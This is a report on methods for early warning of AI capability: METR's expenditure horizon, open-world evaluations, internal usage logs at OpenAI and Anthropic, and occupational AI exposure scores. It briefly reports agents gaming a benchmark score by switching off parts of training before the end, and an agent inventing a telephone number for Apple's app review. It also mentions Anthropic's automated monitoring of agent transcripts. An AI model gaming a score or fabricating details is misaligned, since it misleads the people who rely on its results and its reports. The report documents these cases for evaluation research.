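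METR then started AI agents from a highly optimised version of the program, record number 78, and let each run spend up to $10,000. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Careful checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought around 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project, though he considered most of them simple adjustments of settings. Several times, agents took shortcuts that improved the score but would be useless in practice, such as switching off parts of training just before the end.

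METR estimates the total human effort on the speedrun at $250,000, so even the highest result is a little over 1% of that. This is fairly strong evidence that the tested models could not have driven the project alone. It is not much evidence about newer models, because METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The Decoder notes that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring unfamiliar game-like environments, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8.

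As an early-warning indicator, the expenditure horizon has an advantage over pass-or-fail tests because it can show small improvements long before AI replaces the human effort. Its main weakness is that it is sensitive to the human price, and METR stresses that the $2,500 figure is very uncertain. If a person needed $5,000 for each 1% in the invented example, the AI's horizon would rise from $3,000 to a little over $6,000 even though the AI hadn't changed. A trend across models would be less affected if METR used the same human price throughout.

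The experiment also tests only AI working alone, whereas researchers usually work with AI tools. In principle, a person who knows when to use the AI should do better than either would alone. METR cautions that in its own earlier studies, people with AI sometimes did worse than people without it. A controlled experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI could measure the difference, but it would be hard to organise.

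### Open-world evaluations

Another response to the shortage of long tasks is to study one realistic project closely instead of using a large test set. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). Typically, an agent works on a project that would take a person days or weeks, often with real users or services. People may help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Researchers then read the record of the agent's actions instead of computing an average score.

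Human help matters because benchmarks can underrate a model for trivial reasons. An agent that could complete a whole project may fail because it can't pass a website's check for human users or because it exceeds a limit on requests. A person can easily remove such obstacles in a single project, but doing so across hundreds of tasks is impractical. A single project can also have a much larger budget. For example, Nicholas Carlini used Claude agents, at a cost of about $20,000, to write a C compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

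Across the projects they surveyed, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents could sustain long coding projects when they had good supporting software. When agents had to operate a computer visually, the tasks they could manage were 10 to 100 times shorter than with text. A developer who used a time horizon measured on software tasks to judge progress in operating ordinary computer programs would therefore raise the alarm far too early.

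For their own first experiment, the researchers asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, the agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through its review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The record of its actions also showed that it had invented a telephone number for the review. Checking only whether the app was published would not have revealed this.

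The experiment cost about $1,000. Developing the app took $25 of that, and the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that agents might soon submit apps in large numbers, and informed Apple four weeks before publishing.

They propose such experiments as early warnings because an ability that first requires a large budget and some human help may soon become cheap and common. The capability already exists in these cases, so the warning is about its spread. The app experiment supports this use fairly well, since the low cost of development is a reason to expect imitation.

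A single success leaves an agent's reliability almost unknown. An agent that completes a project only 5% of the time can still succeed on its first attempt. A single failure is even less informative, because an agent that usually succeeds can fail once by bad luck. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates for a given budget, or over many attempts, wherever researchers can afford it.

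The method is also poor at tracking progress over time. Two runs of the same agent can differ more than runs of two different agents, so a handful of runs cannot rank models. Websites and services change, and a later agent may find an earlier agent's solution online. Human help can make an agent look more independent than it was, and often only the people who ran the experiment have checked its results. To reduce these problems, Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to define in advance what they are measuring, do trial runs, monitor the agent as it works, record every intervention, report costs and release the logs.

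Releasing the logs would also help others score the warnings later. For each demonstration, they could record the date, the cost and the help the agent received, then note when ordinary users began doing the same thing without help. The time between the two dates would be the warning's lead time before that ability spread, and a demonstration that nobody repeated within a stated period would count as a false alarm.

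## Reading capability from logs of real use

Developers' deployment logs, which record real use, contain far more data than any single experiment can produce. The logs include many long tasks, which METR ran short of in 2026, because people bring new ones from their work every day. But these users had no reason to keep their requests comparable from one month to the next. Turning their sessions into a measure of capability takes several steps, each of which adds errors.

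### From a session to a success rate

Analysts begin by taking a sample. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a study of the company's coding agent Codex, used a random 0.1% of individual users. A model reads the transcripts so that employees don't have to read customers' private work, and the analysts publish only totals. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September study of the company's own researchers, the chart of success rates leaves out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This rule reduces noise and makes individuals harder to identify, but it has a drawback for early warning because it can hide an ability that only a handful of people have discovered.

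The model then sorts each session by type of task. OpenAI used a list from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. The Anthropic Economic Index instead sorts use by occupation. One session may contain several tasks, and large changes within a broad category can go unnoticed.

Next, the model estimates how long a person would have needed. METR timed people on many of its tasks, but nobody times a person on the tasks in a log. In the Codex study, the judging model could see the transcript, so if an agent struggles for hours and fails, the judge may conclude that the task was a long one. Success would then appear to fall with task length partly because the estimates depend on the outcome. OpenAI describes these estimates as "directional rather than exact."

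Judging success from logs is harder than on a benchmark, where a program checks the answer. A user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. In its September study, OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Suppose 40 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

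The last step is to count human interventions. A person may interrupt because the agent made a mistake, because the request was unclear or because the plan changed, and only the first is clearly a failure of the agent. The count can also overstate the agents' capability, which is probably a more serious error. Someone who runs many agents at once has less time to watch each one, so interventions can become rarer even if the agents have not improved.

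### OpenAI's two studies of its researchers

The September study found that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range had needed at least one intervention. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it now had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is compatible with the intervention finding because the definition allows for human direction, but a reader who saw only the announcement would probably overestimate how often the agents finish such work alone.

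OpenAI's November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reports success without human help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The update used a revised method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so its figures don't continue the September series.

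Success varied more by the type of work than by its length. The next table covers August to mid-October. It adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from an article on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some broader categories may overlap with narrower ones.

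| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

A table like this is more useful for early warning than the overall rate. A developer worried about AI doing its own research needs to know which parts of the work still depend on people, since those parts limit how fast the research can go. As agents take over the easier parts, the remaining ones take up a growing share of researchers' time.

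Other records at OpenAI provide a rough check on the judging model. The company's researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels during 2026, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. Both changes are consistent with the 72% success rate on technical questions, and neither depends on one model judging another's work.

Interviews revealed a change that could not be seen in the success rates. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the main ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that, for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said Codex had helped produce important ideas about pretraining. These are a few people's recollections, and the same group complained about the agents' poor research judgement. Still, anyone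 watching for AI to begin contributing ideas would have to ask researchers, because success rates don't measure who had an idea.

### When the mix of tasks changes

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which would alter the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. This can also make a better model look worse. Suppose people delegate two kinds of task:

| | Month one: share | Month one: success | Month two: share | Month two: success |
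|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 70% | 80% | 50% | 85% |
| Hard tasks | 30% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| All tasks | 100% | 62% | 100% | 57.5% |

The agent improved at both kinds of task, but its overall success rate fell by 4.5 percentage points because people had started to trust it with harder work. They might have done so because they noticed that it had improved.

To measure the change in ability, an analyst can hold the mix fixed. Applying month two's success rates to month one's mix gives 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 30% = 68.5%, a gain of 6.5 points over 62%. Demographers make the same correction when they compare death rates in countries with different age structures.

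The size of the gain depends somewhat on which month's mix the analyst uses. With month two's mix, ability accounts for a gain of 7.5 points. A common compromise is to average the two months:

- The average mix is 60% easy and 40% hard. The gains of 5 and 10 points therefore contribute 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points.
- The average success rates are 82.5% and 25%. Moving 20% of the tasks from easy to hard therefore costs 0.2 × (82.5 − 25) = 11.5 points.
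- Together these give 7 − 11.5 = −4.5 points, the whole of the observed change.

Because OpenAI breaks down its results by task length, an increase in long tasks cannot lower the success rate within the 2-to-4-hour range, but the type of work within that range can still change. OpenAI's September study found notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs between January and August, and these have the two highest success rates in the November table. At least part of the change in mix may therefore have raised the success rate without any improvement in the agents.

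A shift toward easier types of task is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Success rates for the best and worst types in that table differ by 54 points. To raise the overall rate by 23 points without any improvement in the agents, researchers would have had to move about 43 of every 100 tasks from the worst type to the best. Researchers could also have become better at choosing suitable tasks within each type, which the table would not show. Still, the agents probably improved substantially, since the success rate doubled in seven months.

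The best way to settle the question would be to save a sample of old requests, with the code and data as they stood at the time, and have each new model attempt them, so that every model gets the same mix of tasks. A company would have to remove later solutions from anything the agent could search and have someone judge the results again, but only for a few hundred tasks.

### How much of the work Claude leads

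In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a different measure of AI's part in research, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL3 means that AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

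By this measure, Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3 by August, and none had reached AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the rating method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned each a level. The Rundown AI reports that the index weights tasks by human working time.

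The jump from under 1% to 26% could reflect a gradual improvement in ability, because a threshold can make gradual improvement look sudden, as with the all-or-nothing scores in the dispute over emergence. If many tasks were already close to AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of the work to that level. Anthropic could show whether the change was sudden or gradual by publishing the share at every level for every month. The share at AL3 might also give some warning, because a task will usually pass through close collaboration before AI leads it.

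Having Claude grade Claude's contribution is a weakness too. A grader that rates slightly too high near the boundary between AL3 and AL4 could move many tasks into AL4, and a new version of the grader could change the trend. People could check this by rating a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

The weights could push the index in the opposite direction. Suppose a company has two tasks that each take people 50 hours a week, and AI takes over most of the first, leaving people 5 hours of supervision. With the old weights, AI leads 50% of the work. If the company updated the weights to the hours people now spend, the figure would be 5 out of 55, or 9%. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects more broadly that the fraction of work AI does doesn't account for how AI changes which work a company does. Staff may run hundreds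 of cheap experiments that they would never have done by hand, which raises AI's share of the work without replacing any of the old work.

Anthropic's 26% is the share of all research work that AI leads under supervision, while OpenAI's 46% is the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so the two figures are not comparable. A company whose staff delegated only a few easy tasks could have a high success rate and a low share.

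### Agents in customers' hands

Customer logs cover a much wider range of people and work. In OpenAI's Codex study, 80.6% of sampled individual users in May 2026 made at least one request that would take a person more than 30 minutes. The share was 70.2% for requests that would take more than one hour and 25.6% for those that would take more than eight. All three shares had grown since December.

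These figures describe what people asked for, and the agents may have failed at much of it. They also rise when people use Codex more often. If 5% of a person's requests are for long tasks, the chance of at least one long request is about 40% with 10 requests and 92% with 50. To tell whether people are attempting longer tasks or just making more requests, an analyst would need the share of requests that are long. The analyst would also need to know how many of those long requests succeed.

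Running time is another popular measure of autonomy, but it is easy to misread. The study reports that the heaviest 1% of Codex users inside OpenAI regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. Among OpenAI's researchers, the average reached 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per person per day in October. Both figures exceed 24 hours a day, so much of the work must come from agents running in parallel, and neither figure shows that any one agent worked alone for long. Hours also accumulate when an agent is slow or stuck, so they don't measure output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI had 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday in August, but had not shown that this produced 3.1 times as much research.

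A better measure would be the longest stretch an agent works before a person steps in, counted only when the result is good. This would still partly reflect the user's patience, because someone who checks every ten minutes will never record an hour of unsupervised work, even if the agent could do it.

### The gap between logs and benchmarks

In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. The latest models can do software tasks on benchmarks that take people many hours, but they fail at many short tasks inside the companies that built them. Naam estimates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He used OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google DeepMind's release of Gemini 4 Argon, though the Google chart covers only one period.

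Naam extrapolates 80% time horizons using a rule of thumb that they double with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The extrapolated horizons are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's, which implies about 6 hours and 9 hours respectively. Extrapolation is not the main source of the gap, since Naam's chart shows a measured 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model, which is still 15 times OpenAI's figure.

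One reply is that the two sources measure human time differently. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could then take one of METR's programmers 160. This would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about 3.3, or from 20 months of progress to 7 if horizons double every four months. But the tenfold difference is an upper estimate. The reply also assumes that OpenAI's classifier estimated how long an expert would take, whereas OpenAI's September post refers only to the time "a human" would take.

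Impossible or ambiguous requests can have a surprisingly large effect at an 80% bar. Take the earlier example of a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour on clean tasks, and suppose that some fraction of real requests fail whatever the model does:

| Requests that always fail | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 1 hour |
| 5% | 46 minutes |
| 10% | 31 minutes |
| 15% | 15 minutes |
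| 20% | none |

If 15% of requests are bound to fail, the model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and it can do that only on much shorter tasks. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools, and says that none of his overall conclusions change much. The table shows that the result is sensitive to the size of this allowance, which nobody has measured directly.

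People also choose what to delegate, and it can be sensible to delegate tasks that agents usually fail. Suppose an attempt costs $20, checking it takes half an hour, and a success saves four hours of work, with a person's time valued at $150 an hour. Delegating is worthwhile whenever the chance of success exceeds about 16%. As agents become cheaper and easier to check, researchers should try them on even less promising tasks, which lowers the measured success rate. Researchers can also raise the measured rate by keeping the most difficult work for themselves.

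Naam's claim that the gap is widening rests on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. That conclusion depends heavily on the success rate. The following estimates come from fitting METR's curve to just the two success rates that OpenAI gives for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two ranges:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
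|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, the log shows progress almost as fast as the benchmarks' four-month doubling, but at 80% it shows very little. The 80% estimates are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two ranges. The close match with Naam's own figure is also partly luck. Even so, we would expect this pattern if agents were getting better at long tasks while a persistent fraction of requests failed for other reasons.

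Some evidence for Naam's view doesn't depend on estimates of human time. In Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars in credits and computing, and six days. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The team then spent over a hundred hours studying the logs and found that the agents had proposed directions the reviewers thought impressive, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Both runs ended with more than half of the model-use budget unspent. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. But the logs show that the agents had a problem with judgement, which more time would not have fixed. Lee points out that in real workplaces the goal may change and people may disagree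 about whether the work is any good.

Naam is probably right that a benchmark horizon of many hours does not mean an agent can reliably take over hours of ordinary research. But the log of real use can understate capability, because researchers in a hurry write vague prompts and stop early. A developer worried about dangerous abilities should give more weight to the careful test, because an attacker may work harder than a busy employee to draw out those abilities. The log is more useful for predicting how much AI will speed up a company's research.

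### When logs lead and when they lag

A developer's staff use a model before the public does, so internal logs can give outsiders advance notice if the developer shares them. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, valued at public prices, rose from about $160 in July to around $600 in late August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that the rise began when employees gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, usage began to rise five or six weeks before the release on 3 September. However, OpenAI did not publish its chart of this usage until 6 September, so the public got no warning from it.

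Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that thousands of Google employees were already using the model when the company announced it on 30 September. General release followed on 13 October. Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding, robotics and enterprise* (2026) reports that Google's engineering teams submitted over 35% more agent-written code after adopting the model, while rollbacks, in which engineers undo a change, fell by nearly a third. The fall in rollbacks is the more interesting signal of capability, because the increase in agent-written code could simply reflect more use.

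thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who estimates the overall pace of progress from public models alone could also miss an acceleration that is visible when unreleased internal models are included.

Public use often lags behind capability because people take time to change their habits. At OpenAI, where staff had easy access to Codex, the average engineer did most of their AI work with it by December 2025. The legal, finance and recruiting departments reached that point around April 2026. Better models and new features explain some of this delay, but someone using the legal department's log to judge when the agent became useful would still have chosen a date months later than someone using the engineers' log.

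Prices and safety rules can change how much a model is used even when its abilities stay the same. Argon's introductory prices are due to double after 30 November, so a fall in its use in December would be weak evidence that customers were disappointed with it. After OpenAI restricted work with Astra on 7 August, the computing power its researchers assigned to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. They moved most of it to other models. An alarm based on use of the newest model would have become less sensitive just when OpenAI suspected that the model had dangerous abilities.

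A log can also give early warning of a capability if partial success rises steadily beforehand. Suppose we date the capability to the first month in which OpenAI's agents complete 80% of 4-to-8-hour tasks without help. Between March and October, their odds of success on these tasks rose from 0.15 to 0.54, or 3.6 times. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, which the agents would reach about 11 months later, in September 2027, at the same pace. The forecast depends on a steady pace and a stable mix of tasks, but it has a date and a stated test, so OpenAI's later reports could prove it wrong.

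Unlike a benchmark, a log may contain a capability that nobody thought to test, but finding it is hard. Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its main internal platform in August, and that its automatic monitors analysed more than a billion of their decisions. One system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest priority go to human reviewers. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so a surprising success that broke no rule might never reach a human reader. Anthropic could look for such cases by having people read a random sample of transcripts from tasks on which older models always failed and a new one succeeded.

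Outsiders cannot do such a search because the companies own the logs. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Direct access doesn't fully solve the problem. When METR examined the pace of research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

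## How occupational skills are measured and how AI is scored against them

Many forecasts of AI's effect on work start from public data about jobs, which are much easier to get than company logs. But these data describe only the jobs, so someone has to judge or test how well AI can do each part of a job, and the resulting score can change even when AI does not.

### How O\*NET rates a job

O\*NET, which the US Department of Labor sponsors, covers nearly 1,000 occupations. Workers and occupational experts fill in questionnaires about each job. Trained analysts then review the updated information and rate the skills and abilities the job requires. O\*NET uses 239 descriptors, many of which are rated on both a 5-point importance scale and a 7-point level scale.

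*A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), the National Research Council's review of the database, explains the difference between importance and level. Importance runs from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). Level has behavioural anchors, which are short descriptions of specific work. For written comprehension, the anchors range from understanding road signs to understanding a repair manual for missile guidance systems. Speaking is important to both a receptionist and a trial lawyer, but the lawyer needs a higher level of it.

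O\*NET collects data continually, according to its *Supporting Statement A*, but each release updates only part of the database. For release 30.0, O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* lists new skill and ability data for 78 occupations and emerging tasks for 30. At 78 occupations a year, updating all 923 occupations with detailed task data would take about 12 years. A rating can change because the work has changed or because a new analyst judges the same work differently, and either change may take years to appear.

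The European Commission's classification, ESCO, links about 3,000 occupations to nearly 14,000 skills and marks each skill as essential or optional for the job. It gives employers and job seekers a common vocabulary across languages, but it doesn't rate how important each skill is or what level the job requires.

### Skills in job advertisements

Job advertisements reflect changes in skill demand sooner than surveys do. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, used them to measure how quickly the skills in each occupation change. For each occupation, they calculated the share of advertisements that listed each skill in 2007 and in 2019, then added up the absolute changes. Suppose one skill falls from 40% of advertisements to 20%, a second rises from 10% to 30%, and a third rises from 0% to 25%. The total change is 20 + 20 + 25 = 65 percentage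 points, and the third skill is emerging. Deming and Noray found that science and technology jobs changed fastest.

These measures track changes in what employers ask of people. They can give colleges early notice for planning courses, but they are usually a late sign of what AI can do, because employers tend to rewrite their requirements after they have seen new tools at work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. That shift accompanied a rapid expansion in the use of agents, which by August worked six hours for every hour that employees worked.

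Job advertisements also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Employers post fewer in a recession, and a fashionable phrase can become more common in them without any change in the work.

### Computing an exposure score

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation AI could do or speed up. In *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) built theirs from the 52 abilities in O\*NET. They asked crowd workers how closely ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, relate to each ability, then added up the answers to get the ability's exposure value. An occupation's score is the average of these values, weighted by each ability's importance multiplied by its level in that occupation.

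Suppose a job needs only two abilities. Written comprehension has an exposure of 0.8, an importance of 4 and a level of 4, so its weight is 4 × 4 = 16. Manual dexterity has an exposure of 0.2, an importance of 3 and a level of 3, so its weight is 9. The job's score is (16 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.2)/25, or about 0.58.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated tasks by whether a language model could cut the time they take by at least half without reducing quality. A task gets 1 point if a chatbot alone could do this, half a point if that would require additional software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. The researchers rated some tasks themselves, hired people experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models to rate more, and had GPT-4 rate every task separately.

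The next table applies the method to a medical assistant with five tasks. Anthropic reports that Eloundou and colleagues gave authorising drug refills a full point. The other ratings, the weights and the time shares are invented. As in the original method, tasks listed as core in O\*NET count twice as much as supplemental ones.

| Task | Points | Weight | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|
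| Authorise drug refills | 1 | 2 | 5% |
| Record patients' medical histories | 0.5 | 2 | 20% |
| Take blood samples | 0 | 2 | 35% |
| Sterilise instruments | 0 | 2 | 30% |
| Keep track of supplies | 0.5 | 1 | 10% |

- Multiplying points by weights and adding them up gives 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0.5 = 3.5.
- The weights add up to 9, so the exposure score is 3.5/9, or 39%.
- Weighting by working time instead gives 5% + 10% + 0% + 0% + 5% = 20%.

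Both calculations use the same ratings, but the second score is about half the first because the assistant spends little of the day on tasks that AI could speed up.

Using their own ratings, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations where at least 10% of tasks were exposed, and 19% were in occupations where at least half were. They acknowledged that their human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, and that a task list may leave out unwritten skills that a job requires.

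The half point for tasks that need extra software strongly affects the score. In the example, giving these tasks no credit lowers the score to 22%, and full credit raises it to 56%. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven open-weight models rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks, then adjusted the results to match observed use of Claude. With the original half point, their index counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores did. When they gave credit only for what AI could do without extra software, it counted more. They call the size of this credit "a choice that no data can settle." Anyone who sets a warning threshold for the number of exposed workers therefore has to decide the size of the credit beforehand.

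### When the raters change and AI does not

Researchers still use the 2023 scores, which describe the AI of early 2023. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, compare them with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scored 126. By mid-2026 the best models scored about 33 points higher, but the 2023 scores had not changed. An economist who uses those scores to compare 2023 with 2026 is assuming, perhaps unintentionally, that AI's abilities stayed constant.

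Rating the tasks again would update the scores but also introduce differences between raters. When Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4 two versions of their instructions, its labels agreed on only 76% of tasks. Lund and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Yin and others used the original instructions with three newer models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. At that ratio, one model could rate an occupation's exposure at 20% and another at 72%.

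The ranking of occupations is more stable than their exposure levels. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compares ratings by Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 on a different exposure measure, based on how well AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning. Across 894 occupations, Gemini's scores correlated at about 0.97 with those of each of the other two models, but the levels depended on which model did the rating. A list of the most exposed occupations is therefore more reliable than a warning triggered when exposure reaches a fixed level, such as 50%.

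Exposure may also rise because the AI being rated is defined differently. Mouchel and colleagues asked their raters to imagine an agent that can browse the web and use office software, whereas the raters in 2023 had a much simpler chatbot in mind. In the medical assistant example, if such an agent could record medical histories without extra software, that task would rise from half a point to a full one and the total score from 39% to 50%. This increase could reflect a real improvement in AI or just a more generous rater. To separate the two, a researcher could have one panel rate every task twice, once for the AI of 2023 and once for current AI.

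*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) describes another approach, in which raters draw on retrieved documents. The resulting ratings are lower than the 2023 scores for occupations including data entry keyers and information security analysts, and as high or higher for market research analysts. Evidence makes a rating easier to check but probably delays it, since somebody has to demonstrate an ability and write about it before the rater can find the document.

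### Sorting real use by occupation

Logs of how people use AI can be used to check these opinions. Anthropic found that 97% of Claude's observed use went to tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as at least partly exposed to AI. But that use covered far less work than the ratings suggested AI could speed up. In computer and mathematical occupations, for example, it covered 33% of the work, compared with 94% in the ratings.

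The 33% is what Anthropic calls observed exposure. To count as covered, a task needs at least 100 observations of work-related use and a 2023 rating of at least half a point. Anthropic gives full weight to fully automated use and half weight to use in which a person works alongside Claude, then averages across tasks, weighted by the time each takes. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%, and data entry keyers have 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have no coverage.

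The second condition makes the measure less useful for early warning. Mouchel and colleagues point out that if the 2023 raters thought AI couldn't help with a task, its coverage stays at zero no matter how many people now use Claude for it. Models have gained many abilities since 2023, and the measure leaves out any that the raters did not foresee. The condition also makes theoretical exposure part of the score, and *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that such a score cannot serve as independent evidence of adoption.

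The excluded use might be a better indicator. Tasks rated at zero in 2023 accounted for 3% of Claude's use. If that share grew, people might be finding abilities that the raters had missed. An analyst would have to read some of the conversations to confirm this, because conversations assigned to the wrong tasks could produce the same increase.

Coverage could also change because the minimum is fixed at 100 observations. If Anthropic doubled its sample and kept that minimum, a task that used to have 60 observations would have about 120 and would become covered, even if people used AI in the same way as before.

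The latest edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, from June 2026, shows that use also varies widely with the season. Earlier editions relied on samples from single weeks, such as 5 to 12 February for the March edition, but the June edition uses continuous sampling. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample taken then would have made Claude look newly useful to tax advisers.

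Measured autonomy depends on the product as well as the model. The June edition rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Among sessions with Anthropic's Sonnet models, those in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, scored 0.26 points higher than those in its chat and office products. Measured autonomy can therefore rise without a new model when more users move to Claude Code.

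The categories also describe tasks rather than the people who do them, so a manager who writes a program with Claude adds to the use recorded for programmers. In a survey that Anthropic linked to its logs, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions.

The same survey asked about 9,700 users how much of their own work AI could do alone. Their answers were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than the theoretical scores. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. People in highly exposed occupations expected about the same increase as people in less exposed ones. These answers might change quickly after a new model is released, because users can try it at once, but they depend on who replies. People with at least 15 years of experience put AI's share about 10 percentage points lower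 than people in their first year of work. Computer and mathematical workers made up about 30% of respondents but only 4% of US employment.

In a similar study, *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft matched 200,000 Bing Copilot conversations from January to September 2024 to the work activities that make up occupations. An occupation's AI applicability score is high when people often use Copilot for its activities and Copilot completes them successfully. Computing, sales and office support scored highest. The score correlated only weakly with wages (0.13), whereas Eloundou and colleagues had found that better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. Because the score includes success, a better model can raise it even if people ask for the same things. However, the conversations predate most of the agents in current use.

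Each company's usage data covers only its own customers, so *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) averages Claude and ChatGPT use to reduce this bias. It then rescales five exposure measures to the same mean and spread. Rescaling makes occupations easier to compare, but repeating it every year would erase any general rise in exposure. If every occupation's exposure increased by 20 points, the rescaled scores would stay the same.

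### Exposure and employment

An exposure score would be more useful if it anticipated changes in employment. Anthropic compared observed exposure with official projections of job growth for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of exposure. Eloundou and colleagues' scores on their own showed no such link. The link Anthropic found is weak evidence that observed exposure anticipates changes in employment, because the projections are forecasts whose accuracy is not yet known.

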